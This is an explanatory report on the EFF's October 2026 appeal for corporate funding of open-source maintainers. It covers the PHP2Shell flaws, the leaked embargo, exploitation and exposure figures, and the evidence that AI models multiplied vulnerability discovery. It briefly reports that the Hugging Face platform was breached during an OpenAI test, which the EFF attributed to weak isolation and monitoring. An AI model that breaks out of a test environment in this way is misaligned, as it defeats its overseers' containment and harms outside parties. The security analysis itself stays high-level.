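# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's October 2026 case for funding open-source maintainers

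## The October 2026 PHP emergency

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use, change and share, usually for free. Its maintainers review proposed changes, fix faults and release new versions. Some earn a salary for this work, but many do not. On October 23, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, published Cooper Quintin's post "The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source". Quintin argued that AI has made software flaws easy to find, that a few overworked volunteers have to fix them, and that the companies relying on this code should contribute money and people. The post was prompted by an emergency two days earlier in PHP, an open-source programming language.

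PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers and assembles pages when visitors request them. WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento, which people use to build very large numbers of websites, all run on it. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) cites a W3Techs survey that found PHP on 69.7% of websites whose server-side language is known. Many news reports gave the figure as 70% of all websites, which slightly overstates the survey's finding. The nonprofit PHP Foundation has paid developers to work on the language since 2021.

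### Two flaws and ten weeks of secrecy

A vulnerability is a software fault that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Each publicly recorded vulnerability gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. The October emergency concerned two of them, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, soon nicknamed together as PHP2Shell. In the first, PHP could run out of its permitted memory at the wrong moment, leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat that data as valid. In the second, PHP could stop on a serious error and then keep using memory from an earlier visitor's request. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an outsider run their own commands on someone else's server without logging in, which is a form of remote code execution.

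Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that they affect web servers running PHP 5.4 or later. Version 5.4 dates from 2012.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, but work on a fix stalled. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of an OpenAI program for checking open-source code. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code remotely, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw. On August 24, the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to reach the flaw, and OpenAI reported more on September 18.

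The finders told the PHP team privately, and everyone involved agreed to keep quiet until a fix was ready, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. The period of silence, called an embargo, lasted ten weeks, which sounds long for such a serious flaw. It took that long partly because the same faulty pattern could occur in many places in the code, and missing one would have meant a second emergency release.

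The other part was distribution, which Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explained in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, an interview with Barnes (2026). The PHP project publishes source code, but most users never install it directly. They get PHP from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or in a ready-made software image built on a distributor's version, and a fix has to pass through each of these suppliers to reach them. The team therefore gave distributors the fix early and helped to adapt it for old versions that the project no longer supports. It also worked with companies such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, on filters that could block attacks on sites slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted the big cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know. By the end, close to 100 vendors were working to the same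 date.

### How the secret came out

Somebody outside that circle may have known about the flaws by October 17. That day, a request that tried to use them reached one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that attract and record attacks. According to a statement from Amazon reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), the request came through a commercial anonymity network, and Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of the flaws. Someone who knew about them may have leaked them, or the sender may have found them independently. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software supplier Chainguard, says that one of the original researchers mentioned on October 16 that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw by itself the same night, using an AI model and a basic prompt.

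The open leak came three days after the attempt that Amazon recorded. In UTC, the last day went like this:

- October 20, about 15:00: the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Poireault traces them to a post on the forum Hacker News, since deleted, which gave a severity of 10.0 and a release date of October 22. No technical details came out at this point, as Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, notes.
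- October 20, about 20:00: Calif published by mistake a video of its exploit at work. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread.
- October 21, from about 02:00: Amazon saw several demonstration exploits in circulation, and until about 08:00 it recorded further attempts against its decoys, apparently by more than one party.
- October 21, 03:02: Cloudflare switched on its filters.
- October 21, 07:41: Chainguard published software images that contained the fix.
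- October 21, 14:00: the scheduled hour for the PHP project's fixed versions, 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, which came out that day.

Accounts of how early the leak came differ by a day because the release date moved. The PHP Foundation writes that the disclosure went well until two days before the target date, which was then October 22. After the leak, the team moved the release up to October 21. That was about 23 hours after the leak, which is the "one day" in Poireault's report. The Hacker News post therefore gave the original date, which PHP's public notice contradicted. The Foundation still says that the leaked release time was wrong, so the error may have been in the hour. Vaguer rumors may also have circulated before the numbers leaked, since Lorenc dates the first leaks to Monday, October 19.

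The team did not release the fix immediately on October 20 because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Chainguard's move caused so much anger for the same reason. Anyone with a fixed program can compare it with the old one to find the fault, and for more than six hours attackers could do this while nearly everyone else waited for the fix.

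*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Lorenc says that several security vendors had confirmed exploits in real use by Tuesday night, and that the rules of coordinated disclosure permit early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, calls this false and says that the vendors had seen only probing and attempted exploits. Lorenc also says that Chainguard told the group immediately, while Adermann says that the PHP team heard nothing.

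Amazon's record supports Adermann on the main point, though not completely. It contains real attempts with differing code, and Amazon could not say whether any would have worked on a live system. In its notice, the PHP team had reserved the right to release early if attacks began, but it had kept that decision for itself. Barnes, who sides with the Foundation, adds that someone is always probing, so no embargo could hold if probing were enough to end it.

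### What "went down" means

The EFF wrote that a "large percentage of sites" went down on October 21. In most cases, operators deliberately took their own sites offline until they could install the fix.

CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for the EU's institutions, advised organizations that could not update immediately to consider disconnecting internet-facing applications from public networks. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explained that a site in maintenance mode might be taking a security precaution. Several governments and some companies, including Nintendo, took sites offline before the fix existed, according to Greig (2026) in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, a report for the news site The Record. In Japan, banks and airlines suspended services. Krebs, citing Reuters, reports that government websites went offline in Europe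 and elsewhere, and Censys' *PHP2Shell*, a briefing by an internet-scanning company, describes agencies across Europe taking down their sites as a precaution. None of these accounts names a site that an attacker brought down.

The only figure for the number of outages is Greig's rough "hundreds of websites", which probably leaves out a great many small sites whose owners put up a maintenance page and told nobody. Even so, it is far from a large percentage. The malware-analysis service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and a thousand sites would be about 0.02% of that number. The comparison is crude, since one address can host many sites and some sites use several addresses, but the true number of outages would have to be hundreds of times the reported one to reach even a few percent.

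The EFF's phrase may owe something to the forecasts of that morning. Krebs told readers to expect quite a few error pages, reasoning that nearly 70% of websites needed the update. That figure is the share of sites that run PHP. Many of them could update without a visible interruption, and some owners had nothing to do because their hosting company handled it. DreamHost, for example, announced that it had applied the official fixes across its whole network. Operators who did have to act still spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

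### Attempts and break-ins

Reports from that week use "exploitation" to mean both attempts to use the flaws and successful attacks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) uses it for attempts, the first on October 17. Krebs wrote on October 21 that working exploits existed and that attackers were already using them. The same day, the PHP Foundation said its team had found no functional exploit among those in circulation. Calif did have a working exploit of its own. Dusch examined several demonstrations that people were posting on social media and found that they succeeded only against a specially altered copy of PHP.

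*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports figures for attempted attacks from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said it had expected attackers to move much faster. Skilled people could still build a working exploit. Matt Suiche, a researcher at the security startup Tolmo, said a team there had built one in less than a day.

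Firmer evidence arrived over the following days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 hostile requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, with the busiest hour of the episode coming that morning. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers running an unpatched version. These takeovers are the best proof from those first days that attackers could seize servers outside a laboratory demonstration, although Karimi's setup made the attack easier than usual. The security firm Trail of Bits said that it had a much more dependable exploit that worked on ordinary production settings, and that it had not released it.

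As of October 26, no victims were publicly known. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on October 23, but withdrew the link two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none, since an organization may take weeks to notice an intrusion and longer to disclose it.

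Later reports are more alarming. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes an exploit that "ravages servers" by November 4. OffSeq, a site that collects threat reports, lists confirmed real-world attacks, including compromises of Palo Alto Networks devices. A headline and an aggregator's summary cannot establish how many systems were compromised, but they are reason enough not to treat the reassuring position of late October as final.

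### Counting exposed servers

Measuring how much of the web stayed open to attack is harder than the headlines suggest. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts the internet-facing PHP services still on affected versions and those that have moved to a fixed one, with hourly data by country, network and PHP version.

Censys sorts services by the version number that each one reports to a scanner, but a server that reports an old version can already be safe from this flaw. Moving customers to a newer PHP could break programs written for the old one, so distributors commonly "backport" the fix. They insert the few lines of code needed into the version customers already have, without changing its number.

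Backported fixes mattered in October because the PHP project had stopped issuing regular updates for version 8.1 and older. Censys therefore lists no official release for those branches. But some distributors and long-term support companies maintain them, and the PHP security team prepared small source-code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, as EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports. An operator who applied one of these fixes could keep appearing in a count of unsafe versions indefinitely. The count also doesn't account for filters such as Cloudflare's, or for settings that make an attack harder.

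The Censys count is therefore better read as the number of servers to check than as the number that are vulnerable. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, gives the same warning about VirusTotal's figures, which cover PHP's presence on the internet and do not confirm that any given system is vulnerable. A count of reported versions will also miss unsafe servers that hide their version.

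Substantial exposure remains. At least 758,000 of VirusTotal's addresses openly reported versions that the project no longer supports, and Cisco's research group Talos suggested that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a fix. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the Swedish security firm Detectify, told Greig that sites that have gone years without an update usually have nobody monitoring them either. Those sites may never receive the fixes that the PHP team and its distributors finished on October 21.

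## What the EFF post argues and asks for

The EFF's senior policy analyst, Guariglia (2026), says in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* that the organization has represented technology users in court and in policy debates for 35 years and gets less than five percent of its funding from corporate sponsors. Cooper Quintin is a security researcher at the EFF.

Quintin (2026) wrote *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* for people who saw websites go down that week and had never heard of PHP. He first introduces the language, then explains the surge in vulnerabilities, recounts the week's events and calls for support. Within four days, the blogger heatwave_p2p (2026) published a full Japanese translation, *脆弱性の黙示録と、我々がオープンソースを支援すべき理由*.

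### From PHP to the call for support

Quintin introduces PHP as a language for interactive websites and lists Facebook, WordPress, Wikipedia and Etsy as famous sites that use it or started out on it. Because PHP is open source, Quintin writes, its upkeep depends on "a small number of volunteers". Quintin argues that the week's disaster showed the need for more money and more people, and that corporations "should be contributing both."

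That "because" is hasty reasoning. An open license determines what people may do with the code, but not who pays for the work. PHP itself has developers who are paid through the PHP Foundation.

The "Vulnerability Apocalypse" of the title is a popular name for the surge in vulnerabilities that people found with AI in 2026. Quintin measures it with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's collection of CVE records, run by the standards institute NIST. It holds about 400,000 records filed since 1988, including 13,000 from October, with eight days left in the month. Quintin calculates that October accounts for 3% of all recorded flaws, and expects 2026 to account for more than a quarter by the end of the year.

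Quintin credits this almost entirely to AI models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A zero-day is a vulnerability that a program's makers do not know about or have not yet fixed. Finding one and working out how to exploit it used to take so much labor and money that Google kept a team to do it. Now, Quintin writes, anyone with moderate technical skill can find a vulnerability in minutes for a few dollars. In Quintin's example, someone found a PHP flaw by telling an AI model little more than to look for a nasty vulnerability in PHP.

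According to the post, an outside security audit found the dangerous flaw in 2024. PHP's maintainers could not agree on a solution. More importantly, Quintin says, they could not find a way to exploit the flaw, so they postponed fixing it and dealt with security problems that looked more urgent. In August 2026, researchers using the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately rediscovered it, found a second flaw, and worked out how to exploit them. An attacker could have taken over websites, stolen customer data, spied on users or used the servers to attack other targets.

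Quintin then recounts the leak, which left administrators rushing to update before attackers reached them. Quintin writes that more than 33 million websites still run vulnerable versions, but the Censys tracker linked in the post can't confirm that figure.

The PHP Foundation's account differs on one detail. It credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with the discovery and mentions an Anthropic model only in connection with the Foundation's own scan of PHP earlier in the year, as the anoni.net community (2026) points out in *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery*. Quintin may still be right, since Goodtech's *Failles générées par l'IA*, a French news report, says Wiz used several AI systems to confirm the risk.

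The post then moves from PHP to open source in general. Quintin writes that much of the internet rests on software that a few skilled volunteers maintain, sometimes for a small payment. Besides PHP, he cites OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic, and SQLite, a small database built into phones and browsers. These programs run on nearly every computer in the world, and some have only one maintainer. Serious flaws also came to light that week in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, and in GitLab, a platform for managing code. Maintainers who were already overworked now face a flood of reports, some false and many real, and Quintin says their burnout is worse than ever.

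A multibillion-dollar industry depends on products that volunteers created in their spare time and still maintain without pay. Quintin calls this arrangement imperfect and prone to error, and warns that without enough resources the projects could collapse and bring down the internet. He ends by repeating the request that companies whose products could not exist without this code actively help to maintain it.

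### The argument in steps

Quintin's reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models have made vulnerabilities cheap to find.
2. Maintainers therefore face a flood of reports, many of them real.
3. Critical projects rest on a few volunteers.
4. A lack of people and money leaves dangerous flaws unfixed, as happened with PHP.
5. Companies build their products on this code.

Therefore, companies should contribute money and people.

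The post gives the most evidence for its claim that finding flaws now takes little effort, citing the NVD totals, the contrast with Google's team and the one-line prompt. The totals show that more records are arriving, which doesn't necessarily mean that flaws take less effort to find, and the anoni.net community notes that the post gives no primary link for these figures. The prompt bears more directly on effort, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Quintin's source is a LinkedIn post, and the story closely resembles Dan Lorenc's account of Chainguard's own discovery. If Quintin means the same case, the people searching already knew which program to search. Calif, which had no such hint, needed twelve days from the start of its audit, which is still remarkably fast for such an old flaw but much longer than a few minutes.

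Quintin doesn't count the flood of reports and says only that many are real. Quintin also gives little evidence for the claim about volunteers, naming three projects without staffing figures. The PHP Foundation says that PHP's security work depends mainly on a small group of developers it pays.

The neglected PHP flaw is the only case in which Quintin connects a shortage of resources to actual danger, so the argument depends mostly on it. The case is well documented, and the post links to the Foundation's own account. But the 2024 failure was partly a matter of judgment, since the maintainers disagreed about the fix and nobody could show that the flaw was exploitable. A larger team might have settled the disagreement or found an exploit, but it might also have made the same choice. The Foundation blames both the way its security team made decisions and the team's lack of resources.

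The leak does little to support the EFF's argument. Calif and Chainguard are companies, and better pay for PHP's maintainers would not have stopped Calif from publishing its video too soon or Chainguard from releasing early.

Companies clearly build on open-source code, and Facebook and Etsy are fair examples. It is harder to show that they should therefore support it. Quintin's reason is that these companies could not sell their products without the code. That dependence gives a company a motive to keep a project healthy, but the company can also hope that somebody else will pay. Quintin also assumes, without saying so, that extra money and people would get dangerous flaws fixed sooner.

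### What companies are supposed to do

Quintin wants corporations to give open-source projects money and people. Giving people presumably means letting their own engineers work on the projects, though the post does not say this explicitly. Quintin does not name a sum, fund or payment mechanism, or propose a law or government program.

Quintin also doesn't say which companies should pay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear in the post as makers of the models that find the flaws, and Google also as the employer of a team that used to find them by hand. Although the argument starts with these companies' products, it includes no specific request to them, such as paying for checks on the reports their models generate. The appeal applies to them only as it does to any business that relies on open source.

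Quintin's post links to two organizations that offer concrete ways to fund open-source work, but does not present either as an option. One link, as heatwave_p2p's translation shows, leads to an article on burnout from the Open Source Pledge, a campaign in which companies promise to pay maintainers. The post uses it only to support the sentence on burnout. Two more links go to the PHP Foundation's account of the emergency, but Quintin does not mention that the Foundation collects money for PHP's upkeep. In that account, the Foundation makes a wider appeal than Quintin does. It asks for support from companies that build products with PHP, hosting firms, cloud providers and Linux distributors, and also from governments and public institutions, while Quintin does not mention public money.

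The EFF post gives few specifics, and its demand was exaggerated as a result. Goodtech describes the post as a fierce attack on the technology giants' economic parasitism and reports that the EFF wants multinationals to fund maintainers' working time directly. Quintin's wording is milder and does not mention working time.

### The companion post for individuals

The EFF published a companion piece the same afternoon, *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, as the first in a two-part series. In it, Quintin and McKinney (2026) start from the idea that no software is free of bugs. Any program people use has a vulnerability somewhere, and a more complex program is more likely to have one. The public was protected because finding the severe ones took years of training, so flaws that could cripple the whole internet turned up only every few years. Quintin and McKinney think this period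 is over.

The EFF's advice is mostly ordinary digital hygiene. According to the anoni.net community's reading, the EFF tells people to keep browsers and apps up to date and to use a password manager, with a different password for every site, so that a break-in at one does not open accounts elsewhere. It also suggests a tracker blocker such as Privacy Badger, its own free browser extension. According to the Chinese version of that reading, *AI 加速找漏洞之後的個人防護與開源維護* (2026), people should also watch for phishing, which uses fake links to steal passwords, and expect more data breaches and some interruptions to familiar services. People who run a website should check that they or their hosting company have patched PHP.

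The two posts divide the problem by who can act on it. A visitor cannot install a fix on someone else's server, and keeping a phone up to date does not stop a thief from copying a shop's customer records. Separate passwords limit the damage after such a theft, but preventing it is up to the people who write and run the server's software. The second post asks companies to support the people who write it.

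The title says "we" should fund open source, which is odd given this division, because Quintin asks ordinary readers for nothing and sends them to the companion post for what they can do. None of the steps that the anoni.net community lists from that post involves donating to a project.

### How new this is for the EFF

The EFF has dealt with emergencies in open-source software before. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The EFF called it catastrophic and traced it to a simple programming error in widely used software. In its newsletter that week, the EFF pointed readers to guides it had prepared for system administrators and website operators. The companion post in 2026 also offered practical help.

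EFF had already made most of Quintin's diagnosis by June 2026. On June 4, Guariglia told a House subcommittee that AI had dramatically reduced the skill needed to find vulnerabilities. Guariglia also predicted that people would independently find the same flaw more often, making it less useful for a government to keep a flaw secret. Two months later, Calif and OpenAI both reported the same flaw in PHP.

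Guariglia, however, asked government agencies to disclose the flaws they know about and help fix them, instead of saving them for surveillance. Guariglia also asked them to install updates faster, retire software that nobody maintains, and invest in memory-safe software, which is written in programming languages that automatically prevent certain common errors in handling memory. According to Guariglia, the lack of this protection accounts for at least 65% of vulnerabilities, and both PHP2Shell flaws involved mishandled memory. Helping to fix flaws could be stretched to include paying maintainers, but Guariglia did not ask for that.

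The testimony also opposed limits on which AI models companies may release. If the EFF will not support restricting models to slow the discovery of flaws, it has to look for ways to fix flaws faster or produce fewer of them, and Quintin's appeal fits that position.

In September the EFF focused on the AI companies' own conduct. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) asked legislators to address risks that real incidents had already demonstrated, above all the breach of the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. They argued that stronger isolation and monitoring of the system under test could have prevented the breach or reduced the harm. The EFF returned to this subject after the PHP emergency. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, published on November 16, McKinney and Python (2026) open with the failure of some of the world's largest technology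 companies to take basic precautions when testing AI on systems connected to the internet.

The call for corporations to pay for open-source maintenance is therefore probably new for the EFF, though the reasoning behind it is not. The EFF also faces a shortage of labor in its own open-source projects. Citing limited staff and time, it asks volunteers to help find and fix the projects' security problems.

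## Has AI multiplied the flaws being found?

The EFF's argument starts from the claim that AI has made vulnerabilities easy to find, which Quintin supports mainly with the NVD's totals. The NVD holds roughly 400,000 records, of which 13,000, or 3.25%, date from the first 23 days of October 2026. Quintin expected 2026 to account for more than a quarter of all records by the end of the year.

The security firm Brandefense, cited in *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery*, counted 86,533 records from January 1 to October 25, against 48,151 in all of 2025. That is an average of about 290 a day, which would bring the year's total to about 106,000, or 25.3% of a database of about 419,500. If October's much faster rate of about 565 a day continued, the year's total would be about 124,400, or about 28% of the database.

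Newer data support the higher figure. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has 17,001 records for October, 17,223 for November and 109,348 for the year up to December 5. Epoch AI takes its records directly from the CVE Program, and its count for 2025, 47,801, differs slightly from Brandefense's. Adding the records published since Quintin's post to the 400,000 gives roughly 424,500, so records from 2026 already made up more than a quarter of the total with 26 days left in the year. At November's pace, 2026 will end with about 124,000 records.

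The growth in reported vulnerabilities has slowed. In heatwave_p2p's translation, the caption under Quintin's chart calls the increase exponential. That was fair in the summer, when the monthly total grew by 22% to 26% in each of July, August and September. It then grew by 14% in October and 1% in November. One flat month doesn't show that the surge is over, especially since a vulnerability usually isn't recorded until somebody has written a fix.

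### What a CVE record measures

Epoch AI's dates, like those in most CVE statistics, show when a record became public, so the monthly totals lag behind discovery, sometimes by years. The record for the PHP memory flaw, for example, came out about two years after a developer saw the first signs of it. Quintin, however, treats the October records as flaws that people found in October.

A record can also cover several flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari, Ohfeld and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's account of the discovery, describes four exploitable bugs that share two CVE numbers. According to *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed in a single release 271 old bugs that an Anthropic model had found. Yet Mozilla registered only 176 records from January through April. Counting records can therefore understate how many flaws researchers are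 finding.

The records also vary widely in severity, although Quintin calls them all critical, as the anoni.net community notes. On the standard scale, "critical" means a score of at least 9 out of 10. Only 1,609 of October's 17,001 records (9.5%) scored that high. Another 6,883 rated high (7 to 8.9), and the other half had a medium, low or unknown rating.

The mix of flaws did become more severe in 2026. High and critical flaws rose from 41% of Epoch AI's records in 2025 to 50% in 2026, up to December 5. *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, by the security company Trend Micro, cites an analysis in which the critical share fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and projects a further decline. In Epoch AI's data, the critical share instead rose from 8.3% in 2025 to 10.6% in 2026. The two sets of figures come from different databases, and different organizations may score similar flaws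 differently. Epoch AI generally uses the score from the organization that assigned the CVE number, which is often the maker of the affected product.

Critical records peaked at 1,814 in August and fell to 1,439 in November, while the total kept rising. Medium-severity flaws accounted for more than half of that growth. This matters when using the October total to judge the danger, because the later part of the surge consisted largely of less serious flaws.

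### How many flaws attackers use

A high score describes how much damage an attack could do, but most flaws never turn up in a known attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists the vulnerabilities it knows attackers have used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Brandefense counted 272 additions to the catalog between January 1 and October 23, 2026, or about three for every thousand new CVE records.

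The ratio is rough because the two numbers cover different sets of flaws. CISA adds a flaw when it learns of attacks, however old the flaw is, so some of the 272 entries are from earlier years. Many 2026 flaws have had only weeks or months for an attack to come to light. CISA's list is also far from complete. Trend Micro cites an estimate from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, that about 5% of all published flaws eventually show signs of exploitation.

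Comparing the list with itself over time is more useful. Trend Micro reports about 186 additions in 2024 and 245 in 2025, an increase of 32%. At the pace of its first ten months, 2026 would end with about 335, an increase of 37%. The number of CVE records is on course to rise by about 160% over the same year. Known exploitation is therefore growing only slightly faster than it did before the surge, even though the number of published flaws has more than doubled.

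That is mildly reassuring about attacks so far, but it doesn't make the extra flaws harmless. If Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had quietly fixed the PHP flaws with the PHP team and nobody had attacked, the records would have shown two more unexploited flaws, but people would still have had to write and install the fixes.

### Wider cataloguing and the surge after April

Some of the growth is unrelated to new discoveries. Organizations can number flaws that they previously left out of the CVE system, or go back and number old ones. Linux gained the right to assign its own numbers in February 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, then began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes that developers had carried back to older versions.

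This kind of bookkeeping explained most of the increase in the first months of 2026. Gamblin, who analyzes CVE data, counted 20,293 records from January through April, 46% more than FIRST had forecast in February. GitHub, the code-hosting service, had expanded its cataloguing team and was assigning CVE numbers to old, unnumbered open-source advisories. Its output rose from 785 records in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws no other organization has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together, those two increases roughly equaled the year-over-year rise in the CVE total.

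Gamblin concluded in May that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". Gamblin forecast that fewer than 1% of the records GitHub and VulnCheck would publish in the rest of the year would need urgent attention, meaning they appeared on CISA's list or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. Gamblin also put flaws discovered by AI at less than 1% of all records, but predicted that AI would become much more important in the second half of the year.

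Gamblin's revised forecast is a useful baseline because it assumed that the wider cataloguing would continue. The table compares it with the records that Epoch AI counted.

| Month of 2026 | Gamblin's May forecast | Records published | Critical records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 673 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 928 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1,313 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 1,814 |
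| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 1,557 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 1,609 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 1,439 |

Gamblin expected 65,632 records for the full year, and the total passed that in September. From May through November, organizations published about 46,600 more records than forecast. That excess equals almost three-quarters of the growth from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. Cataloguing may have expanded again after April, which could explain some of the excess, but explaining all of it would take several more efforts on GitHub's scale.

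### The evidence that AI is responsible

The timing fits well with AI having increased the number of flaws found. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave trusted partners access so they could secure their software. OpenAI started a similar program on May 7. The monthly total then rose every month through November.

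Epoch AI also sees a large jump around the April announcement, and suggests that partners' early use of Mythos may have added to March's records. Based on Gamblin's daily figures, part of that jump may instead have come from Patchstack, a company that catalogues flaws in WordPress add-ons. It published 268 of the 490 records that came out on March 5 and 248 of the 619 on March 25.

Anthropic said that by May 22 users of Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 bugs of high or critical severity, not all of them public. The CVE system published about 19,600 records at those levels in all of 2025. If half of those bugs became CVE records over the following months, one model's early users would account for a noticeable part of the surge.

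OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) reports a similar result for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In one run, an automated system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel and generated a patch for each. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control over it. The run found almost as many flaws as the whole CVE system published in an average week from January through April (1,085, according to Gamblin).

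It is much harder to say what share of all records began with an AI model. One approach is to search the credits in security advisories. In late August, CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a search tool from Luxembourg's incident response center, listed OpenAI under 27 names, and the eight most common covered about 100 advisories. In August alone there were 12,252 new CVE records. But credits normally name the person or company that reported a flaw, and few mention the tool. One of the 27 names, credited in four advisories, is an exception because it consists of an OpenAI model's name and its reasoning setting. The search also misses researchers who use a model but sign only their own names.

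AI can raise the count in other ways. Developers who use AI can write more software, which gives researchers more code to find faults in. AI can also make it easier to write up a flaw that somebody found by hand. But much of what researchers report is very old, so new code cannot explain it. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, a list of the company's write-ups, includes a 37-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and another that had been in the web software Squid since 1997.

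Quintin's statement that AI drives the research almost entirely is too strong for 2026 as a whole, because the growth in the first four months came mostly from cataloguing. AI is the most likely main cause of the growth since May. The evidence for this is the timing and a few very large results, but no published count separates the flaws found with AI from the rest.

### How researchers found the PHP flaws

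The PHP emergency is Quintin's central example of AI's power, but the finders describe a larger human role in it than Quintin does. *php2shell* (Calif, 2026) traces the story to 2004, when the security researcher Stefan Esser discovered the first remotely exploitable vulnerability connected to PHP's memory limit. In 2020, someone reported that running out of memory could stop PHP from cleaning up temporary files, but little came of it.

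The next clue came from the 2024 security audit by the French firm Quarkslab. Quintin credits the audit with the discovery, but the PHP Foundation says one of its contracted developers noticed the first signs of the flaw while fixing a different problem that Quarkslab had reported.

AI models did not expose the danger immediately either. The Foundation scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, with help from the open-source security project Alpha-Omega, but the full danger became clear only with the August reports. Calif had also searched PHP earlier in the year for a different kind of memory fault and found nothing exploitable in a standard installation. It did not expect to find anything critical when it started the new audit on July 30, because in its words "everyone and every lab" had already examined PHP with AI.

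Calif found its first lead within a few days, after "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings". The researchers then looked for better versions of the attack and found two that worked reliably. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) names the model that Calif used as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini's Fortune report, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026), also gives that model a key role. The breakthrough came from the model working with someone who knew where PHP had been weak 22 years earlier, but neither Calif nor OpenAI says how many hours people spent on the work or which steps the model completed alone.

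Wiz used AI mainly to turn a flaw into a working attack. Tzadik and colleagues write that an exploit required an exceptionally complex chain of steps, near the limit of what human researchers could manage in practice, and repeated testing and adjustment for each program it targeted. Using AI models that they do not name, the Wiz researchers built and adapted exploits for several applications in hours.

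This makes PHP an awkward example of AI finding flaws with little effort. As far as the Foundation's account shows, people found the underlying problem in 2024 without AI's help. They lacked proof that anyone could exploit it, which AI later helped to supply. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes researchers turning a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

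A project with too little time can reasonably postpone fixing a flaw that nobody knows how to exploit, which is partly what the PHP team did. Tzadik and colleagues expect complexity to stop being a meaningful barrier as exploiting flaws takes less time and expertise. If they are right, maintainers will need to re-examine many old bugs they set aside as impractical to attack, even if nobody reports any new ones.

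### Whether minutes and a few dollars are enough

Quintin claims that anyone with moderate technical skill can find a vulnerability in minutes for a few dollars. The cost he gives is close to accurate in some remarkable cases. In July 2026, the security firm Searchlight Cyber used a version of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to find a way to run code remotely on WordPress, which the firm estimates runs a third of the web. The firm calls this a $25 experiment.

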